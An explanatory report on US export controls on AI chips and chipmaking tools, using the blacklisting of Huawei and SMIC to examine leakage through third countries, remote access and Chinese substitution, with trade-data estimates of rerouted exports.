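# US chip blacklisting as a precedent for AI chip export controls: leakage through third countries and Chinese substitution

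## What did the United States cut off, and what would count as a leak?

US export controls on semiconductors forbid firms to send certain chips, chipmaking machines and related technology to China, or to named Chinese buyers, without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The United States has restricted some of these exports for decades, but it tightened the rules sharply from 2018, first against individual companies such as the telecoms manufacturer Huawei and then, from October 2022, against every buyer in China for the most capable products. The newer rules centre on AI accelerators, which are chips built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Most of the ordinary chip trade has continued throughout. This policy of cutting trade links only in sensitive technologies is called selective decoupling.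 The blacklisting of firms is the obvious precedent for the controls on AI chips, and under both, Chinese buyers may find another way to get what the rules withhold.

### The supply chain

An AI accelerator depends on firms in several countries. Nvidia's engineers in California lay out billions of transistors with electronic design automation software, most of which comes from Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and from Siemens EDA. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends the finished design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs.

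TSMC builds the circuit on a silicon wafer layer by layer. It lays down a thin film, prints a pattern on the film with light (lithography), etches away the unwanted material, and repeats the cycle many times. Finer patterns fit more transistors on a chip. The industry names each generation of process, or node, in nanometres, although the number has not measured anything on the chip for a long time. The advanced nodes are roughly the 7-nanometre class and below.

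Printing the finest chip patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Each costs over $100 million and only a handful of chipmakers own any, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). A chipmaker without EUV can still reach about 7 nanometres with older deep ultraviolet machines by splitting one pattern into several simpler exposures, but this takes more steps and wastes more chips. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other chipmaking equipment.

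The processor also needs memory that can supply data quickly enough. Accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives modern HBM's speed as 3.35 terabytes a second, compared with 25 gigabytes a second for conventional memory. Three firms make nearly all HBM. In 2023 SK Hynix of South Korea had 53 percent of the market, Samsung 38 percent and the American firm Micron 9 percent.

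Server makers then mount the accelerators, often eight to a machine, alongside ordinary processors and networking equipment. These companies include American brands such as Dell and Supermicro and Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, with plants in several countries.

This concentration makes control feasible. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that hardware is easier to govern than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share, because chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and because a few firms dominate design, EUV lithography and fabrication. But the United States holds only some of these steps. Fabrication, lithography and most of the memory belong to firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, so Washington has had to reach them through law or diplomacy.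 Supply is also no longer concentrated once finished servers leave the factory, because they pass to many distributors and data-centre operators, and sellers become much harder to monitor.

### The legal instruments

The basic instrument is the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a list of products and destinations, and an exporter who wants to ship one of those products applies for permission, which BIS grants or refuses. A licence requirement is weaker than a ban, and its effect depends heavily on how officials review applications. Nearly all applications fail under a presumption of denial, but many may pass under case-by-case review, so BIS can loosen a control without removing anything from the list. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, then its second-best AI chip, to China, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal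 Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) records. The following month BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register, set the terms. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

"Blacklisting" usually refers to the Entity List. It names foreign firms and bodies that the US government judges to be acting, or that it thinks might act, against US national security or foreign policy. Anyone who sends controlled goods to them needs a licence. The list's weakness is that it covers only the entities it names. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Honor, which Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. The Bureau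 of Industry and Security (BIS) did not list Honor, which resumed dealing with US suppliers. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to cover affiliates at least half owned by listed entities, but suspended it that November during the US trade truce with Beijing. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

Listing Huawei stopped American firms from selling to it, but a foundry in Taiwan could still make chips that Huawei had designed. BIS closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. Almost every advanced chip factory contains some American equipment, so the rule covers almost all advanced production. From May 2020, a foundry anywhere in the world that used such equipment needed a US licence to make chips for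 Huawei. Later versions of the rule cover advanced computing chips and, since December 2024, chipmaking machines. The rule asserts US authority over foreign companies on foreign soil, and it is more effective where the local government cooperates. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking tools in 2023, after negotiations with the United States.

Product-wide controls apply to a whole country. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, calls these policies "general" and distinguishes them from "firm-specific" ones such as Entity List additions. Since October 2022, chips above a set level of performance have needed a licence for any customer in China, whether a university or a weapons laboratory, so officials no longer have to work out who is behind a buyer. A firm can escape a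 blacklist by changing its name or owner, but the weakness of a performance limit is that a chip designer can stay under it by building a slightly weaker chip.

The table lists the main actions in order, and the Congressional Research Service documents most of the rules from 2020 to 2025. The action against ZTE used a separate instrument, a denial order, to penalize the company for breaching a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea.

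| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | BIS forbids US firms to supply ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer |
| October 2018 | BIS puts Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory chipmaker, on the Entity List |
| May 2019 | BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List |
| May 2020 | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei |
| December 2020 | BIS puts SMIC, China's leading foundry, on the Entity List |
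| October 2022 | BIS controls advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools for all buyers in China |
| October 2023 | BIS redraws the limits to cover chips that Nvidia had adapted for China |
| December 2024 | BIS controls HBM and adds 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
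| August 2025 | BIS approves sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China for a 15 percent share of proceeds |
| September 2025 | BIS extends Entity List restrictions to majority-owned and half-owned affiliates |
| January 2026 | BIS sets conditions for licensing stronger AI chips to China |
| November 2026 | BIS requires a licence for chips going to data centres that give Chinese companies large-scale remote access |

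### What stayed open

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the approach "small yard, high fence", which meant strict protection for a few technologies and open trade in the rest. The controls did not cover legacy chips, which are made on processes of about 28 nanometres and above and are used in cars, aircraft, industrial machinery and household electronics. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service reported that China still had access to mature-node technology, materials, some chipmaking tools, some advanced chips under licence, joint research, staff training and rented computing.

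The October 2022 rules affected five of the 17 customs codes for chipmaking equipment that Bonnet and colleagues track, and neither of the two codes for wafers. American firms shipped $4.2 billion of chipmaking equipment directly to China in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. That was down from $6.8 billion in 2021 but three times the 2014 figure.

Many tools can make both legacy and advanced chips, so a factory that may lawfully buy them for legacy chips can use them for advanced ones. CSIS describes two SMIC plants, one for legacy chips and one for advanced chips, connected by an automated overhead track that carried wafers between them, so they were effectively one factory.

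### What officials wanted

One of several reasons officials have given for the controls is military. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Cold War export controls and their lessons for China, quotes Sullivan on using controls to impose costs on adversaries and "even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities". The worry is military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of putting commercial technology to military use. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, a Commerce official said in October 2023 that Beijing was trying to divert civilian computing and AI technology into surveillance and into supercomputers for military-civil fusion programmes.

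Holding back frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, became an explicit US aim in October 2022. According to AI Frontiers, US officials had been following the "scaling laws", the observed tendency of AI models to improve when trained with more computation, and concluded that whoever lacked the best chips would fall behind. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the whole series of rules since then as an effort to limit the computing that Chinese companies can get for developing and deploying frontier models, military and civilian alike.

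The controls are also meant to preserve the American lead in technology. In September 2022 Sullivan said the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. BIS has also sought to slow China's progress towards a self-sufficient chip industry. The Trump administration has put more emphasis on selling, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes exports of American AI hardware and software to allied countries. Bonnet and colleagues judge that the main objective has shifted from national security towards economic and geopolitical rivalry. That is a fair reading of the record, though officials still justify each rule on security grounds.

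How much a leak matters depends on which of these aims it affects. Military users may need few chips. By January 2023 Chinese military and affiliated institutions had bought H100s in small batches from sellers inside China, according to CSIS, and Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on computing do little against small specialised systems, giving military AI as their example. A few hundred smuggled chips could therefore do real damage to the military aim but hardly any to the aim of holding back frontier AI, since training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together. A Chinese company that rents that many chips in Malaysia can train a frontier model, but the Chinese army is unlikely to run secret work on servers in another country. Because the lead is a ratio, a given number of leaked chips matters less to it the faster American companies build.

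### Leakage and its routes

Leakage is anything officials meant a control to withhold that the target still obtains, whether legally or illegally. Four routes matter for AI chips.

The first is diversion, in which an exporter declares a permitted buyer, perhaps a data-centre company in South-East Asia, and the goods go on to China. The usual method is transshipment, which means moving goods through a third country on the way to their final destination. This is lawful in itself and very common in the electronics trade. CSIS cites press investigations of smuggling orders above $100 million, some of them for complete servers. Diversion can also begin at the foundry. Until 2024, a shell company illegally obtained chips from TSMC for Huawei, more than two million of them according to AI Frontiers, so an accelerator with a Huawei label may contain diverted chips.

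Remote access lets a Chinese company use chips in a data centre abroad over a network, so the chips never enter China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity in this way fell outside the export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows this gap. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to prevent the use of data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipment.

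Sales of chips just under the limit are legal. After the October 2022 rule, Nvidia cut the speed of the link between chips on its A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. Although the A800 complied with the limit BIS had set, it counts as a leak because a chip that does nearly the same work as the banned one defeats the purpose of the ban. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo plainly agreed, warning that if a company redesigned a chip around the cut-off to enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The licensed sales of the H200 differ because the government itself chose to withhold less, so those chips count as leakage only against the original aim.

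Domestic substitution, the replacement of withheld foreign goods with goods made at home, is a different kind of loss from smuggling. A smuggled accelerator eventually wears out, the next one depends on a supply chain that Washington can still restrict, and importing it doesn't help Chinese factories learn to make their own. A Chinese plant that makes accelerators can keep making them, and the revenue funds the next generation. The American supplier may lose the customer for good, and future controls become less effective as Chinese producers learn to do without foreign tools and memory. The two routes also interact. AI Frontiers observes that Huawei has less need to expand production at home if it can smuggle chips in large enough numbers. Better enforcement may have the opposite effect.

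A control can still have some of its intended effect after China finds substitutes, because the substitutes may be worse or more expensive. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* makes this argument, citing an estimate that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent. Some of today's Chinese chip factories would exist even without the controls, since Beijing adopted its national plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, four years before the action against ZTE.

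### A common unit

Adding up smuggled Nvidia chips, rented servers and Huawei accelerators requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity that matches the rated 8-bit arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, about 1,979 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, is rated at 296 trillion, so it counts as 0.15 H100e. For the threshold in the November 2026 rule, BIS uses "total processing performance", which is roughly trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a data centre reaches the threshold of 12,000,000 when it provides Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

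The unit leaves out memory, which matters more than arithmetic for some work. When a model generates text, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The H20 can move 4.0 terabytes a second to and from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so it is far better at generating text than you would expect from its rating of 0.15. The H200 counts the same as the H100 because their rated arithmetic speeds are equal, even though the H200 has faster memory.

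H100e totals also leave out software. Developers have written most AI code for Nvidia's programming tools, and moving it to a Huawei chip takes time and reduces performance. Real workloads also seldom reach a chip's rated speed. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, and a tally based on the manufacturer's rating can put it higher. H100e totals are therefore likely to overstate the computing power of Chinese-made chips and understate that of the H20.

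## What happened when Huawei and SMIC were cut off?

Huawei makes telecoms networks and phones, and its subsidiary HiSilicon designs many of the chips inside them. In late 2018 only Huawei and Apple were selling phones with 7-nanometre processors, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, and TSMC made the processors for both. Huawei was a leading chip designer but had no advanced factory of its own. SMIC, the obvious Chinese alternative to TSMC, began selling 14-nanometre chips only in 2019.

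### The gap in the 2019 listing

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, and added another 46 affiliates that August. The US government accused Huawei of selling technology to Iran in breach of sanctions and of obstructing the investigation. The security concern at that stage was mostly Huawei's 5G network equipment, and chip design became a target later.

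The listing only partly cut Huawei off from US suppliers. Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx made many of their chips in other countries, where the rule as then written did not apply, and kept selling them to Huawei. A temporary general licence also let companies keep existing Huawei networks and handsets running. BIS extended it until August 2020. When BIS asked for public comment on further extensions, all thirteen companies and trade associations that replied wanted to keep the licence.

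The foundries were a bigger gap. HiSilicon used American software to design replacements for American chips, and foundries abroad made them on American equipment. Industry sources told CSIS that US chip companies were losing Huawei's business mainly because of these replacements, not because the listing stopped them from selling. So for a year Huawei had both a strong motive to drop its American suppliers and the means to do it. In the US Commerce Department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, Secretary Wilbur Ross complained of this "indigenization effort" but pointed out that it still depended on US technology.

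BIS used that dependence in May 2020, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. The extension covered a chip only if the factory relied on essential equipment derived from certain US technology or software, the chip followed a Huawei design, and the maker knew that the chip was going to Huawei (Federal Register, 2020). Chips already in production on 15 May could ship without a licence until 14 September.

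The condition about design still let Huawei buy standard chips that another company had designed and a foreign foundry had made. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed that condition in August. Its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) applied the control to any chip made with the specified US technology if Huawei was the purchaser, an intermediary or the end user, or if the chip was going into a component that Huawei had ordered. BIS listed 38 more affiliates on the same day, many of them Huawei cloud-computing units. Ross said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* that Huawei had been working through third parties to get around the earlier restrictions.

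TSMC's lawful supply to Huawei ended in September 2020, sixteen months after the listing.

### The fall in sales

Huawei spent much of those sixteen months stockpiling chips. CSIS estimates that it built up about two years' supply. This helps explain why Huawei had the highest revenue in its history in 2020, even though it had been blacklisted the year before.

Huawei's revenue fell 28.5 percent in 2021, from 891 billion yuan to 636.8 billion. Revenue from the consumer business, which includes phones, fell by nearly half to 243.4 billion yuan, according to Fierce Network's *Huawei revenue drops, profits jump in 2021*. That drop accounts for almost the whole decline. Phones suffered most because they need advanced chips in large numbers, and Huawei had essentially lost access to 5G phone chips. It sold 240 million phones in 2019, and in early 2023 it told investors that it hoped to sell 30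 million that year.

The loss of TSMC was not the only cause. The 2019 listing had also deprived Huawei of Google's version of Android, which mattered a great deal to buyers outside China. The sale of Honor removed that brand's phones from Huawei's accounts after 2020, although they remained on the market. Huawei sold Honor in response to the chip shortage, so that it could save its stock of chips for network equipment and its most expensive phones. It also sold its Intel-based server business. *Huawei Logs First Annual Revenue Drop* (Li, 2022) attributes the year's 76 percent rise in net profit to selling such businesses and to better efficiency. Huawei was never close to collapse. Its *Annual Report 2021* shows that it spent 142.7 billion yuan on research and development that year, 22.4 percent of its revenue.

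### SMIC's softer listing

After losing access to TSMC, Huawei needed a foundry in China, and SMIC was the only one near the advanced nodes. US officials had anticipated this. In July 2019 they persuaded the Dutch government to cancel ASML's licence to export an EUV machine to SMIC, according to Reuters reporting cited in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In September 2020 BIS told suppliers by letter that certain exports to SMIC now needed a licence, and on 18 December it put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List.

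Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70 entities to Entity List including many in China* reports that most of the companies listed the same day as SMIC faced a presumption of denial for all items. For SMIC, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) applied that presumption only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and reviewed all other applications case by case.

Very little chipmaking equipment is uniquely required for any one generation of chips. Industry sources told CSIS that chipmakers moving from 14 nanometres to the next generations sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment. Suppliers truthfully made this point in their licence applications, and BIS frequently approved them. Tools that American companies built in Singapore or Malaysia often needed no licence. According to a Reuters count, BIS approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's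 suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, along with 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's. These sums are the most that suppliers were allowed to ship. Actual sales were far lower, at least to SMIC, whose entire revenue in 2020 was about $4 billion. But the approvals do show that officials read the rule narrowly. According to CSIS's sources, BIS did not typically refuse applications for SMIC's most advanced plants until after August 2021.

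In practice the listing blocked little except EUV machines, which the Dutch decision had already blocked. SMIC could buy nearly everything it needed to make 7-nanometre chips if it could do the lithography with deep ultraviolet machines.

### Multiple patterning

In lithography, the wavelength of the light limits how close together the printed lines can be. The standard formula is R = k₁λ/NA, where R is half the distance from one line to the next (the half-pitch), λ is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. k₁ depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet machines use 193-nanometre light and a numerical aperture of 1.35, so R is at least about 36 nanometres and the lines must be at least 72 nanometres apart, or closer to 80 in a working factory. A 7-nanometre-class chip needs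 some lines about 40 nanometres apart. EUV light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, can print them in one exposure.

Multiple patterning gets around the limit by building one dense layer from several sparse ones. In the simplest version, the factory prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, applies a fresh light-sensitive coating and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Another version needs only one exposure. The factory prints a row of temporary ridges, coats them with a thin film, and strips away the film everywhere except on the sides of each ridge. It then removes the ridges, which leaves two thin walls for each ridge and doubles the number of lines. Repeating the procedure doubles the number again.

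TSMC had reached mass production at 7 nanometres this way by 2018, so SMIC was following a known path. But the method raises the cost of each working chip. Every extra round takes time on expensive machines, so the same factory finishes fewer wafers. Each round can also ruin chips, because a stray particle can break a line and a second pattern that lands a few nanometres out of place can cause a short circuit. Because these losses compound, twenty additional steps that each spoil 1 percent of the chips would reduce the factory's output by 18 percent.

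Yield is the share of usable chips on a finished wafer. CSIS's industry sources put SMIC's 7-nanometre yield at about 50 percent in 2023, whereas TSMC had achieved 76 percent in 2017, also without EUV. CSIS assumes that each wafer is priced at $10,000 and holds 550 phone chips. On those figures, a working chip costs about $36 at SMIC's yield, about 50 percent more than the $24 at TSMC's. This comparison doesn't account for the possibility that SMIC's wafers may cost more to make.

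Larger chips have lower yields. In the simplest model, where defects fall at random, yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area and A is the area of the chip. If a phone chip has a yield of 50 percent, a chip four times the size has a yield of 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. Real yields are higher than this because defects tend to cluster and designers include spare circuits, but they still fall as chips get larger, and AI accelerators are among the largest chips made. This is one reason SMIC's 7-nanometre process appeared first in small, simple chips for mining cryptocurrency, then in phones, and only later in accelerators.

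### The Mate 60

SMIC was selling those mining chips by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier, but they attracted little attention outside the industry. On 29 August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a processor that HiSilicon had designed and SMIC had made on an improved 7-nanometre process. Chinese state media presented the phone as proof that US sanctions had failed.

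SMIC advanced despite US controls meant to hold it back. Its listing was explicitly meant to keep it from making chips at 10 nanometres and below, and the October 2022 rules were meant to push Chinese chipmaking back to a stage before 14 nanometres. Yet SMIC could make a phone processor in quantity, which is much harder than making a mining chip. One industry source told CSIS that SMIC had capacity for 35,000 advanced wafers a month across two plants and was using about a third of it for 7 nanometres. At 550 chips a wafer and a 50 percent yield, that would be nearly 40 million working phone chips a year. HiSilicon had evidently kept its design skills too, since CSIS judged the processor at least equal to the best Western phone chips of the 7-nanometre era.

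That era, however, had begun five years earlier. Huawei's Mate 40, launched in October 2020 with some of the last processors TSMC made for the company, had a 5-nanometre chip. The Mate 60's chip was therefore made with a less advanced process than the one Huawei had been selling three years before, and Apple was about to release a phone with a 3-nanometre processor.

The phone also depended on foreign technology. CSIS's experts said that Chinese toolmakers could supply less than a tenth of the types of advanced equipment that a 7-nanometre factory needs, and that no such factory anywhere ran without American tools. Huawei had probably designed the chip with pirated American software, because US suppliers had been unable to renew its licences since 2020. The memory chips came from SK Hynix, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei and was investigating how Huawei had obtained them.

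The Mate 60 is weak evidence about the October 2022 controls because SMIC had been working on the process used for the phone's chip since at least early 2020 and had bought most of the equipment before the stricter rules took effect. Japan's controls on chipmaking tools began in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, with some deliveries permitted until the end of the year. The phone is better evidence about the 2019 and 2020 rules, especially the wording "uniquely required".

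SMIC may also have obtained some of its equipment illegally. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis alleged that SMIC was ordering tools for 28-nanometre production and using them for 7-nanometre production. CSIS's sources disagreed about illegal diversion, and nobody had produced proof either way. One source called illegal diversion of materials and spare parts "rampant", while others said that the stories of complete machines being diverted were false and that independent traders, not US companies, were diverting the parts.

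### The dies from TSMC

The most valuable leak in this period came through TSMC. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that dismantles electronics, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators and found that TSMC had made its main die, the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits. TSMC had produced a matching die for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to the cryptocurrency-equipment company Bitmain. TSMC reported the matter to the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

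The number of dies Huawei received is less certain than the fact that it received them. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate more than 2.9 million, while AI Frontiers puts the figure at more than two million. The newer Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for at most 1.45 million of those accelerators. Patel and colleagues call the stock a "die bank" and conclude that it sustained Huawei's accelerator business through 2024 and 2025, while SMIC was still struggling to increase production. If they are right, much of the apparent Chinese substitution in those years relied on dies made in Taiwan.

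The dies got through because the 2020 rule depended on what the foundry knew. A front company could place the order in its own name, and TSMC had no duty to presume that an unfamiliar customer with a large, powerful design was a front.

In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof with its foundry due diligence rule. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made on a process of 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip that needs a licence, unless an exception applies. One exception covers designers that BIS has approved, or that have applied for approval and submit to checks. Another applies if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, well below the count for a leading accelerator. The foundry's own confirmation suffices only if the chip is packaged outside China. This condition matters because a foundry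 that ships bare dies cannot see what the customer later assembles from them.

The rule addresses the trick Huawei used, though it may be less effective for other kinds of chip. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has kept using shell companies to get network switches and server processors from TSMC, including a processor made on a 5-nanometre process, which is more advanced than any used for the Ascend line. This is their inference, not an official finding. If it is correct, Huawei gains more than the chips themselves, because each one made in Taiwan frees capacity at SMIC to make an accelerator.

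### Applied Materials and the Korean assembly line

Among the equipment leaks, the one from the American toolmaker Applied Materials is the best documented, because the company has admitted the conduct. The machines were ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The company built them in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and had long shipped them directly to SMIC.

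In spring 2020, expecting restrictions, the company began planning what it called a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would partly build each implanter and send it to a subsidiary in South Korea with the remaining parts. The Korean plant would finish and test the machine, then forward it to SMIC. When the BIS letter about SMIC arrived that September, a managing director told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. The first shipment left in March 2021, while the company's applications for licences to ship from Massachusetts were still pending.

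The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) lists 54 completed shipments up to June 2022 and two attempts, together worth about $126 million. Applied Materials did not hide the buyer, so this was not diversion in the usual sense. Its trade compliance staff had concluded that assembly in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines and made them foreign goods, outside the US rules. That test comes from customs law and is not in the export regulations. BIS describes the conclusion as a misunderstanding, but the order also shows a clear commercial motive. Implanter sales to SMIC were worth $112–150 million a year, the company's whole business with SMIC was worth more than $1 billion, and foreign competitors were offering to deliver at once. SMIC said that the implanters were the bottleneck in expanding its Beijing plant.

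In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million. The penalty is twice the value of the goods, which is the legal maximum, and the second-largest in the history of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the agency's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The company must also audit its compliance, and it faces a three-year export ban if it breaks the terms. The fine has some deterrent force, but it is about 1 percent of the company's 2022 revenue, and it came almost five years after the first shipment, when SMIC had already had years to use the machines.

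### Recovery at a price

Huawei's revenue has grown every year since 2021. It reached 880.9 billion yuan in 2025, Pan and Chen reported for Reuters, which was only 1 percent below the 2020 record. The table compares 2020, 2021 and 2025. Its 2020 figures for consumer revenue and profit are calculated from the percentage changes reported for 2021.

| Billion yuan | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
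| Total revenue | 891 | 637 | 881 |
| Consumer business | about 480 | 243 | 345 |
| Net profit | about 65 | 114 | 68 |

Huawei's consumer revenue was still more than a quarter below its 2020 level, but growth in other businesses made up the difference, including 45 billion yuan from a new car technology business. Huawei regained first place in mainland China's smartphone market in 2025, with shipments of 46.8 million and a 17 percent share, according to Omdia's *Mainland China's Smartphone Market Declined 1% in 2025* (2026). It led vivo by less than a million phones. IDC (2026) reports that Huawei's Chinese shipments rose by roughly another 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while the market shrank. Worldwide, Huawei has not come near the 240 million phones it sold in 2019.

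The company also spends more to maintain its position. Huawei (2026) reports spending 192.3 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, or 21.8 percent of revenue, and a good part of that went on software, chips and tools to replace what it could once buy. Returning to its old revenue after five years is not a full recovery, because without the restrictions Huawei would presumably have kept growing after 2020, though we don't know by how much.

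The pattern was similar at Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese maker of storage chips. BIS listed it in December 2022 with a presumption of denial for all goods, much harsher terms than SMIC's. YMTC had to shelve its most advanced product, a 232-layer memory chip. By autumn 2023, newspapers reported that it had regained enough confidence to restart advanced production, thanks to subsidies, Dutch and Japanese machines, American equipment it already owned and better Chinese tools. The stricter listing seems to have caused more initial damage without preventing a recovery, although Dutch and Japanese suppliers could still sell to YMTC for most of that time.

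Delay helped the Chinese companies throughout. Three years passed between SMIC's listing and the last deliveries that the Dutch government allowed under its old rules. Chinese chipmakers bought so much equipment in anticipation of new controls that suppliers called it "non-market demand", and in July 2024 the heads of ASML and the Dutch toolmaker ASM said that their Chinese customers were struggling to absorb all the equipment. Patel and colleagues describe the same rush to buy each time Washington acts before its allies, with Japanese suppliers charging extra for rushed orders. They estimate that Samsung sent seven million stacks of HBM to China in the month between the announcement of the HBM controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline.

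Blacklisting delayed Huawei considerably, even if it only postponed Chinese progress. The company went three years without a new 5G phone processor, and the one it eventually got used older technology and cost more. The damage began only when BIS extended the rules from American exporters to foreign foundries, and by then Huawei had had more than a year to prepare. A cut-off that took full effect on the first day would probably have hurt Huawei more, but BIS has not yet tried one against a company of that size.

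## Did trade reroute, and did production come back to the United States?

Huawei and SMIC may not be typical. Economists have since looked for the same pattern in customs records and company accounts. Most find that American chip sales to China fell, but they disagree about how much of the loss Chinese buyers made up elsewhere. Those who looked for new customers to replace the ones American suppliers lost in China found none.

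### Separating the controls from everything else

Chip exports rise and fall for many reasons. Demand soared during the pandemic and dropped sharply in 2022, and Beijing was financing new factories throughout. A fall in US chip exports after October 2022 therefore proves little about the effect of the controls unless it is compared with an estimate of what exports would have been without them.

Bonnet and colleagues made that estimate by comparing monthly exports from the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia between January 2017 and August 2024. The data cover 32 customs codes for chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment. They marked the codes affected by four rounds of US rules, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023, when the October 2023 revision took effect. They left out additions to the Entity List.

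Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose, as an invented example, that European exports of a controlled machine to China double while exports of the same machine to the rest of the world grow by 25 percent. Sales to China have grown 60 percent more than sales elsewhere (2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6). But China might be buying more machinery of every kind, so we compare this with a machine that the US does not control. Suppose exports of that machine to China grew by 20 percent and its exports elsewhere stayed flat. Dividing 1.6 by 1.2 gives about 1.33, so we estimate that the US control raised European sales to China by about a third.

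A regression does this for all products and countries at once. In simplified form, exports equal exp(βD + fixed effects), where D is 1 for a controlled product going to China after the control began and 0 otherwise. The fixed effects account for anything else that affects all of an exporter's sales of one product in a month or all trade between two countries in a month, and for the usual level of trade in one product between two countries. The control changes exports by 100(e^β − 1) percent.

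### Who sold less and who sold more

For US chips, β is −0.243, a 21.6 percent fall in exports to China. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.125 and a 95 percent range from a 39 percent fall to no change. When Bonnet and colleagues counted only the months in which some trade took place, they found a larger and firmer fall of 36 percent. American exporters kept selling in the same product categories but sold less.

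They found no clear change in US exports of chipmaking equipment. But the other six exporters sold 66 percent more equipment to China than the comparison would predict, with a 95 percent range of 38 to 100 percent. That is roughly $11.45 billion a year above the average before the controls. The table breaks the estimates down by exporter, and "weak" marks a result that is significant only at the 10 percent level.

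| Exporter | Equipment sold to China | Chips sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | no clear change | −22% (weak) |
| European Union | +139% | no clear change |
| Japan | +65% | −16% (weak) |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| South Korea | no clear change | no clear change |
| Malaysia | no clear change | no clear change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |

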